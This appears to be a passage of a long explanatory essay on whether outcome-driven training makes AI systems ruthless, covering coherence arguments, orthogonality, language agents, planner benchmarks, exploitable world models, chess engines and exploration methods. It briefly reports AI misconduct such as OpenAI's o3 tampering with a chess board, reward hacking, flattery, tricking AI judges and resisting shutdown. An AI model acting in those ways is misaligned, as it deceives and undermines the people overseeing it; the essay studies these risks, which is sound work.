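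Even if the estimate is right, it may be a poor measure of danger. A commenter notes that a complete RL training program fits into about 500 lines of code. The parts of a model that set its goals and style of reasoning might also contain little information, yet matter far more than factual knowledge, such as what it knows about pastry shops. Byrnes largely agrees. Ten bits could be enough to change what a model does with everything it learned by imitation.

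Levoso also suggested that a language model could keep human-like goals through RL. Another commenter puts the chance of this above 50%, at least for systems short of superintelligence, if developers keep training the model to have a good character. Byrnes replies by returning to the sealed world. A system that keeps learning for centuries needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this has to be a measure of success. The more the system learns from that measure, the less human text shapes its behaviour. The commenter answers that developers could keep character training as a fixed share of everything the model learns, so that its influence never disappears. The model could also judge new lessons by the values it already has, as people often do. Byrnes gives no decisive reason why this must fail, but nobody has shown that it would work over such a long time.

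### The money pump

Byrnes's argument depends on how engineers build capable systems. An older argument would apply to a system of any design, because it concerns the consequences of inconsistent choices.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with C and 10 coins.

| Trade | Item afterwards | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
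| Start | C | 10 |
| Swap C for B | B | 9 |
| Swap B for A | A | 8 |
| Swap A for C | C | 7 |

The agent now has the item it started with but has lost 3 coins. After ten trades, it has no coins left and is holding B. Philosophers call this a money pump. The usual conclusion is that a competent agent would avoid this, so its preferences must form a consistent order.

Some AI safety researchers go further, and argue that a sufficiently competent agent must act as if it maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers each outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic theorem in the 1940s. It assumes that an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

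- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

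If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher value of Σ p(x) × u(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. The agent in the money pump breaks transitivity, so no such function exists for it, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

### Why the theorems don't establish dangerous goals

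Rohin Shah accepts the mathematics but argues that it implies little about behaviour. In *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), he points out that utility can depend on the whole history of what happens. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. The agent in the money pump also maximises expected utility if it values the sequence of trades itself. MacDermott and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to measure goal-directedness.

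To rule out such cases, we have to assume that the agent cares about something like the coins and items it ends up with. The ten trades then clearly waste money. But this assumes that the agent cares about results, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step in the argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that an agent that breaks a condition must end up worse off than it could have been.

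Completeness is the weakest point. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo, and adding or subtracting £1 wouldn't give it one. If it holds a ticket to Rome, it might swap this for a ticket to Oslo, then swap back for a £1 charge, leaving it £1 worse off. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up Rome, it would refuse Rome minus £1, while still having no preference between the two cities. Thornley has since proposed using such gaps in preferences for safety, by training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no reason to spend resources on resisting shutdown.

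The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it does not follow that it will maximise expected utility.

The best reply concedes that coherence arguments don't prove that capable systems will pursue goals, but maintains that there is pressure in that direction. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021) that a system that cares about results even a little, and notices it is wasting something, has a reason to become more consistent. Training can have the same effect even if the system doesn't notice the waste. For example, if an agent's reward depends on how many coins it has left, training will make it less likely to trade in circles and lose coins. Nobody would pay to train a robot that only twitches, even though its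 behavior is consistent.

John Wentworth and David Lorell apply similar reasoning to incomplete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose an agent judges plans by speed and safety, and prefers one plan to another only if it is at least as good on both. The agent may turn down a change that adds 3 points of speed but removes 1 point of safety, and later turn down one that adds 3 points of safety but removes 1 point of speed. If it had accepted both changes, it would have gained 2 points on each measure. An agent that expects many such offers therefore does better if it settles on an exchange rate between speed and safety, which makes its preferences complete. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent missed a gain but never chose anything worse than what it had turned down.

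I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes.

But Grace later questioned whether the force is strong enough to make AI dangerous. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she suggests that systems could be very useful while pursuing goals only loosely, and that nobody knows how close to a perfect maximiser a system must be to pose a serious threat. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has even proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent.

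An agent with perfectly consistent preferences also need not be dangerous, since it could care mostly about keeping its promises. Conversely, Byrnes points out in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* that a ruthless agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences and want something other than its exact reward. It is ruthless because it doesn't care whether people live or die. If he is right, critics could be entirely correct about money pumps without weakening his argument.

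### Would an intelligent system be monomaniacal?

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. It is the usual answer to the many people who doubt that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would devote itself to making paperclips, because they expect it would reflect on the goal and see that it was pointless.

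The reasoning starts from the difference between means and ends. An agent that predicts better can work out which factory will produce more paperclips. It may also learn that humans consider the project absurd. Neither fact gives it a reason to stop unless it already cares about something else, such as human opinion. For example, AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, pursues whatever reward its environment supplies, and nothing in its calculations could lead it to reject that reward as trivial.

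Even if there are moral facts and a superintelligent system would discover them, as a philosopher might object, this would help only if understanding a moral fact also motivated any agent that understood it. Many people seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

Even an AI smart enough to understand what its designers had meant might not act on it. Byrnes illustrates this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and explain that they created humans but made a mistake, because we were supposed to eat our children. We would understand their intention and fight them anyway.

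The intuition comes partly from seeing that intelligent humans have many interests. Byrnes agrees that an AI might want a complicated mixture of things, but argues that this wouldn't make it less dangerous unless the mixture included concern for people. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show that developers are likely to build a brilliant paperclip maker, or that every way of training an AI leaves its goals independent of its abilities. Training a model to imitate people seems to link the two, because the model learns from the same text how people solve problems and how they treat each other. The thesis does mean that developers can't rely on intelligence alone to make a system decent.

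### Goals written in words

If the source of an agent's goals matters so much, a different architecture might make agents safer. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). By "language agents" they mean systems that use a language model for reasoning but store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary text. One of their main examples is from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 25 such agents lived in a simulated town. The researchers gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. It decorated a café and invited other agents, several of whom came.

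Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with RL agents on three familiar problems. An RL designer has to express a goal as a reward, and may get it wrong. Even with the right reward, the agent may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training. It's also hard to tell what the agent has learned, because its goals and plans are encoded in millions of weights. The designer of a language agent can write "hold a party at the café", rely on the model to interpret that sensibly, and read the agent's plans to check.

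The case depends on some assumptions that look less secure than they did in 2023:

- The language model must interpret the goal as its author meant it. OpenAI's o3 had its goal in plain words and still tampered with the chess board.
- The written goal must keep controlling what the agent does. Summer Yue's email agent apparently lost a crucial instruction partway through its task.
- The written plan must reflect how the agent really chooses its actions. Byrnes observes in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that imitation naturally produces readable reasoning, while RL generally rewards only the result and gives a model no reason to stay readable. So far, most models' reasoning has remained fairly legible.
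- The underlying model must not acquire goals of its own in training. This was easier to assume when models learned mostly by imitation.

The last assumption matters most for the question of architecture. Two agents could have the same loop, tools and memory but run on different models, one trained almost entirely by imitation and the other with a great deal of RL. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reasons for optimism apply much better to the first agent. Much of the safety they attribute to the architecture may therefore come from training. Writing goals and plans as text still has an advantage, because a person can inspect and edit text much more easily than a planner's learned estimates of value.

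### What experiments could check

Byrnes's claim about imitation could be tested by an experiment that he says nobody has done. Researchers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. They would then give the trained model several linear algebra textbooks, without changing its weights, and ask it difficult questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes firmly predicts that the model would fail. If it succeeded, that would be strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can build on a field absent from its training, although using a textbook is easier than inventing the subject. A failure would be less informative, since a larger model might succeed.

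He has also listed results that would confuse him, which is a weaker commitment than saying they would change his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model from random weights with RL alone and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model went through so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if RL produced solutions that the original model had only about a 1 in 10^100 chance of finding, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers.

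The most practical test comes from *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), where Byrnes predicts that more of any one kind of training will bring more of the bad behaviour specific to it. Imitation should reproduce human vices such as jealousy and spite, and human ratings should encourage flattery. Automatic checks should lead to ruthlessly literal pursuit of whatever passes, and training with another language model as judge should lead to attempts to trick it. Researchers could start from a single model and increase one kind of training at a time. If more training against automatic checks made the model more capable but no more willing to cause damage the checks don't detect, the link between pursuing outcomes and ruthlessness would look much weaker.

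Researchers could test the coherence argument by offering the three-item trades to models of different ability and counting the coins each one loses. Grace's version predicts that training will reduce these losses wherever waste lowers the reward. If models that lost fewer coins also did more damage in a separate test of indifference, the critics would have to explain why. Thornley's proposal also predicts that agents can keep gaps in their preferences and still be good at their tasks.

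To test Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, researchers could put several versions of a model, each trained with a different amount of RL, into the same agent architecture with the same written goal, then edit the goal partway through a task. If the architecture provides the safety, every version should follow the edit and respect the unwritten conditions of the task about equally well. If the versions with more RL follow the words of the new goal but ignore what its author obviously wanted, then storing goals as text won't be enough to make an agent safe.

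## Planning toward a fixed goal

A planner clearly pursues a goal, because a programmer specifies the goal and the program only searches for a way to reach it. If single-minded pursuit makes systems narrow, as it does according to the rigidity answer, we should be able to see why in how planners work.

### How a planner searches

The A* example with the mill and the bridge used a road map, but the method doesn't need one. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968) as a way to find the shortest path through a network. The points in the network can be anything, including arrangements of objects, with actions that lead from one arrangement to the next.

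Suppose blocks A and B stand on a table, with block C on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move shifts one block, and only a block with nothing on top of it can move. A* can estimate the number of moves left, h, by counting the blocks that aren't yet resting on the right thing. One move fixes at most one block, so this estimate is never too high.

| Moves made | Moves so far (g) | Blocks out of place (h) | Total (f) |
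|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C onto B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C onto the table | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C onto the table, B onto C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C onto the table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Two of the three opening moves tie with a total of 3. If A* tries moving B onto C first, B is where it belongs, but A is at the bottom of a tower of three and the only possible move is to take B off again. A* therefore returns to the other option and puts C on the table. From there, moving B onto C also has a total of 3, and moving A onto B then completes the tower. No unexplored option has a total below 3, so no shorter plan exists.

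A* can run out of memory because it stores every arrangement it reaches. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten have about 59 million. On large problems, planners usually give up the guarantee of a shortest plan and use rougher estimates to find a working plan quickly.

For a game like Go, programmers struggled for decades to write any good estimate at all. Monte Carlo tree search gets its estimates by playing the game out many times. Each round has four steps:

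1. Selection: the program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already tried, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. Expansion: it adds the position that this move leads to.
3. Simulation: it plays from there to the end of the game, in the simplest version by choosing moves at random.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the record of every move along the path.

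During selection, a common rule is to follow the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where w is the move's wins, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much to explore. If one move has 60 wins in 100 tries, another has 4 wins in 10, and c is 1.4, they score 0.90 and 1.36. The program tries the second move next, despite its worse record, because ten tries are too few to rule it out. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, uses the same kind of tree but replaces the random playouts with a neural network's evaluation of the position.

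### What a planner has to be given

Both methods need a model of the world that predicts the result of each action, and a formal test of success. General-purpose planners usually read these from files written in a standard language called PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a delivery firm. One file defines the types of object and the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities. Another lists the particular trucks and packages, their starting locations, and the goal, such as having a certain package in London. The planner returns a sequence of actions, such as loading the package in Paris, driving to London and unloading it.

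Before the planner can act on a request to get a present to someone's sister in time for her birthday, a person has to translate it into objects, actions and a goal. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) notes that this need for exact descriptions causes difficulties for robots in the real world, where much is uncertain.

Planners aren't tied to one subject. The same program can run a lift, coordinate rovers on another planet or solve a box-pushing puzzle, as long as someone writes new files describing each task. A planner's narrowness and indifference both come from its reliance on a formal description, because it can't work without one and can't take account of anything the description omits. So a planner can be both narrow and indifferent without one causing the other, which counts against the simplest form of the rigidity answer. If something else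 could write the descriptions, the planner could handle more subjects while still pursuing only the goal it was given. Language models can already do some of this work, and they have written their own planners for the unfamiliar games in a test called ARC-AGI-3.

### Planners and language models on the same problems

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with planners on problems that suit planners well. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks or needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. An earlier benchmark often used for language models stopped at five blocks.

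Each language model had one attempt at each task and no tools. It read the same PDDL files as the planners, along with two worked examples from other kinds of problem and a checklist of common mistakes. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A separate program checked the language models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan, solved 234, and two other leading planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205. The table also includes a second test, in which the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

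| Kind of task (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and take images | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
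| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: gather spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The language models did best where a plan repeats the same few actions, as in making sandwiches for a long list of children. When tasks kept their original names, planners still led in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. The gap was widest in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Gemini's overall lead is small and holds only against each planner individually. Together, the three planners would have solved at least 253 tasks, because different planners were best at different kinds of task.

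Replacing the names makes no difference to a planner, which never uses the meaning of a word like "drive", but it does affect language models. GPT-5 went from solving 205 tasks to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often worked out what the puzzle was anyway. For instance, it could recognise Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It consistently recognised four kinds of task and never recognised the other four. But it solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain how well it did.

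The same reasoning suggests how the model plans. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from scratch. With the three blocks above, this happens to give the shortest plan, but with a tall tower that needs one change near the top, it would waste many moves. This method reliably reaches the goal without comparing alternatives, so a system can succeed as often as a planner while being a much less thorough maximiser.

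This matters when the task demands a shortest plan, which the experiment didn't. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners are still decisively better at such tasks, and that they know of no method in which a language model generates the whole plan and can guarantee that it is the shortest. Planners also use far fewer computing resources. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, over 100 times the planners' memory limit. Even where language models solve as many tasks, they use orders of magnitude more energy and time.

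Language models have become better at planning very quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. In 2025, Goebel and Zips tested nine language models on a separate benchmark of 93 easier problems. The best model solved 63.4%, and all nine struggled to mix drinks or tidy a house in simulation. It would have been reasonable then to say that language models can't plan, but it would be wrong now.

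Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's improvement probably came from training aimed at problems that require reasoning. That would fit the outcomes answer, but the models also differ in size and data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It does show that a system that can do a very wide range of tasks can match specialised planners at their own task. It doesn't test indifference, because the files contained everything that counted.

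### When the planner's model is wrong

A robot often has no one to write its files, so engineers train a network to predict what each action will lead to, and a planner then searches for actions with good predicted results. The network will make some mistakes, and the planner is more likely than chance to run into them, because it searches for the plan with the best rating and the network wrongly rates some plans as excellent.

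Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. In one task, called Wall, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms and reach the position shown in a goal image. A network called DINO-WM predicted, in compressed form, what a camera would show after any sequence of actions. The planner tried 300 sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted endings were closest to the goal, and generated 300 new sequences similar to those 30. It did this for 30 rounds.

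The researchers ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round. Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The network's predictions for the chosen plan kept improving throughout the standard 30 rounds. The planner had a working plan at some point in the search for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122.

Searching longer can lead to a worse plan. For example, one plan might end 10 cm from the target when the network predicts 9 cm, and another might end 80 cm away, behind the wall, when the network predicts 1 cm. A short search may find only the first plan, but a longer search is more likely to find the second too, and the planner will then choose it because its predicted distance is smaller.

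Using the network's predicted distance from the goal to tell working plans from failing ones was also about as good as guessing. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped on Wall, but not on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In that task, nearly all the actions were already within that range, but the planner had combined them into a sequence whose outcome the network mispredicted.

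Tian and colleagues trained a second, small network to infer the agent's action from two consecutive predicted states. Plans lost points when the inferred actions didn't match the planned ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% with the same amount of search. The faulty plans there had exploited training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images, and correcting those records and retraining raised success to 82%. In this case, better data or a better score fixed most of the problem without making the planner less single-minded.

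The problem itself is older. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* describes planning as, in effect, an attack on the planner's own model.

This 2019 paper gives the example of a chemical reactor with three valves. The planner proposed abrupt changes to the valves, and its model's predictions drifted far from what happened. In a working plant, such changes could do damage even if the goal were harmless.

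*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a learned model could ever be safe from this. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

where J is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a park or along a road. Its model predicts 10 minutes for the park and 12 for the road, but the park gate is locked and the detour makes it 30. The model and the world rank the two routes in opposite orders, so the model is exploitable. If it had predicted 28 minutes for the park and 25 for the road, it would have been wrong about the road's time but would still have ranked the routes correctly.

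The paper proves that, over large sets of policies, a model can't be exploited only if it ranks every pair of policies as they rank in the world, or rates all policies the same. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety. Looking less far ahead can help, because prediction errors have less time to build up. The paper derives a horizon within which any exploitation stays below a chosen size.

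The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that a planner will find it. In practice, the damage varies widely. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when an agent swung up a jointed pendulum. It suggests the differences were small because the agent planned only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step.

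Pursuing a goal harder makes planners with learned models more capable only up to a point. Past that point, their plans score better according to the model but do worse at the actual task. This gives the rigidity answer some support, though not for the usual reason. The goal in these experiments was correct and complete, and the planner failed because its model of the world was wrong.

### Search and judgement in chess

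Chess lets researchers separate the contribution of search from that of learning. The rules are known exactly, so a program can predict precisely how each move changes the board. But no program can search to the end of most games, so it has to evaluate unfinished positions, and today's engines learn to do this.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play chess using judgement alone. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program chose the legal move the network rated highest, without searching through later moves.

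The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches a new one. It was still clearly weaker than Stockfish, whose estimates it had learned from.

The researchers also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles, played with and without tree search. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

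| | Network picks a move directly | Network rates the position after each move | Network plus 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added more than 400 Elo points to each engine, compared with the stronger way of using its network alone. The quality of the network mattered about as much. Leela's network without tree search came close to AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and the searchless transformer, at 2299, scored well above AlphaZero's network alone.

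The transformer's play relies on search that happened before training, as with the lookup table for tic-tac-toe. Stockfish used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce the estimates the transformer learned from.

Search can't always make up for poor judgement, either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated itself as almost certain to win. It kept a winning rating for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. A transformer trained by Monroe and Chalmers rated a draw as by far the most likely result, without any search. Looking further ahead didn't help Stockfish because it also misjudged the positions at the end of each line.

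The strongest engines now combine the two. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to judge positions, and it won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last hand-written rules for judging positions. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. The network in Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions rated by a Leela network, so much of Stockfish's judgement now comes from a rival engine that learned by playing itself.

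Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the main engine championship in early 2026 by 59 points to 41. It had beaten Leela in the previous final by 57.5 to 42.5. These engines became far stronger, but their only goal is still to win the game, and their abilities are no broader. Peak skill can therefore rise a long way while range, goal and indifference stay the same.

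### A model-free agent that plans

In all these engines, a programmer wrote the search, so anyone can find it by reading the code. A network trained by reward might develop a search of its own that doesn't appear in the code. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside one model-free agent and found that it made plans, although the label "model-free" seems to rule this out.

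The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent's network had a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and it updated this memory three times before every move. Earlier research had shown that agents of this kind played better when they had extra time before moving. This suggested that they were planning, though a good set of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

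The researchers first trained simple probes to read the agent's memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board, which shows that the agent's memory held information about its future moves.

When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the agent worked. In one level, it started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. If there are three options at each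 step and the goal is ten steps away, searching forward means checking up to 3^10 (59,049) sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle check about 2 × 3^5 (486).

A probe can find information that a network never uses, and the same doubt applied to the map that Arghal and colleagues found in a language model. Bush's team therefore tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They then altered its memory to mark the squares on the short route as ones never to step on and the start of the long route as the way to go.

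The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers was altered. Random changes of the same size worked only about 30% of the time. Making the agent push a box the long way was harder. This worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The agent's later plans changed to match, so the memory was guiding its moves.

The team also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra updates. Its plan became more accurate over those updates, and it solved levels that it otherwise failed. Copies of the agent saved during training showed that waiting began to help at about the same time as the plans appeared. The agent was rewarded for solving puzzles, not for planning, and it learned to plan because planning helped it solve them.

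This is strong evidence about one small agent in one game. Sokoban suits the network unusually well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and each push affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Their evidence for the forward and backward search comes from studying examples, and it is weaker than their evidence from altering the memory.

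Still, the result supports the forum commenter's objection that powerful model-free agents look goal-directed. It also complicates the proposed warehouse experiment, which would run the same robot with and without a planner. If training the robot to deliver parcels had already produced a planner inside its network, switching off the engineers' planner would not stop it from planning. The researchers would have to search the network for plans to know what they had removed.

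## Learning from a single reward in unfamiliar tasks

A planner starts with a description of its problem, but an agent that learns from reward may start with only a score and have to find out by trial and error what raises it. Trial and error works badly when the reward is sparse (too rare to learn from), and it can also fail when the reward is deceptive (rising along a path to a dead end).

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) illustrates two problems in designing rewards, using the example of a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. If the robot earns a reward only on arrival, it may need a long series of correct actions before it earns anything. If the designer rewards it for getting closer instead, it may end up in a corner that is near the machine but separated from it by a wall. Detailed rewards also make reward hacking more likely, where an agent scores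 well without doing what its designer wanted, for example by driving through the wall.

In the small maze below, # is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal.

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# . # # # . #
# S . . # G #
# # # # # # #
```

Suppose the robot's score rises as it gets closer to G, with distance counted in squares across and down, ignoring walls. At S, the distance is 4. Two moves to the right cut it to 2, but then a wall blocks the way and the robot can only move farther from G. The route that works goes up twice, right four times and down twice, and the distances along it are 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A robot that always takes the better-scoring move will never start on this route, and one that does start won't get closer to G than the dead end until its seventh move.

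Rewarding the robot only for arriving removes the trap but gives it almost nothing to learn from. A robot that picks one of four directions at random for each move has a 1 in 65,536 chance (1 in 4^8) of arriving in eight moves, and each extra square on the route would divide that chance by four.

Given a map of this maze and the same distances, A* would also try the dead end first. It would then switch to the other route because it keeps a list of untried options. So a learner can fail here because it doesn't remember its untried options, rather than because of the goal it pursues.

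### Ignoring the objective

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested a more extreme remedy by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The program repeatedly copied the best-scoring networks with small random changes, sometimes adding new connections. One version gave high scores to networks whose robots finished close to the goal, and the other to networks whose robots finished somewhere new. The novelty score was the average distance from a robot's final position to the 15 nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. This score did not depend on the goal's location, although the program stopped once a robot reached the goal.

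As a check, the researchers also gave networks random scores.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding nothing in particular, because several dead ends lay near the goal. In the medium maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always worked, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while rewarding closeness needed about 56,000.

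Novelty search stops working in the last row, where the maze's outer walls were removed. A robot could then reach new places by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty is a useful guide when the surroundings limit how many different things a robot can do.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved a two-legged robot. In 15 seconds, it walked an average of 4.04 metres when evolved with novelty search and 2.88 metres when scored on distance. Over 40% of the distance-scored runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. A robot that falls forwards covers some distance immediately, whereas the first clumsy attempts at a walking rhythm may cover less.

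Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective, and later work supports that caution. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) kept the objective in a similar maze but split it into parts that add up to the original, each counting a robot's progress toward the goal within one region. To choose each parent, their program put the regions in random order, kept the robots that did best in the first, then the best of those in the second, and so on. A robot that did very well in one region could therefore be chosen despite a poor total. This found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, a popular method that deliberately preserves variety, though they didn't compare it with novelty search.

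### Returning before exploring

Lehman and Stanley later worked with Ecoffet on Go-Explore, which keeps the objective and explores more carefully. RL agents usually explore by mixing random actions into their play. If an agent has crossed a dangerous room once, a random action on the next attempt may kill it before it reaches the far side again. The agent may also lose track of places it hasn't finished exploring.

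The researchers' best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, traps and keys in which points are rare. Go-Explore repeats four steps:

1. Pick a saved situation from an archive, favouring the promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Save any new situations, and replace an old record if the new path to the same place is shorter or scores more.

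The program shrinks each screen to a coarse image, so similar situations share one entry in the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, compares the exploration to lighting one room of a house, then the rooms next to it, until the whole house is lit. A second stage trains a policy on the best paths, with random disturbances added so that the policy can't succeed by repeating a memorised sequence.

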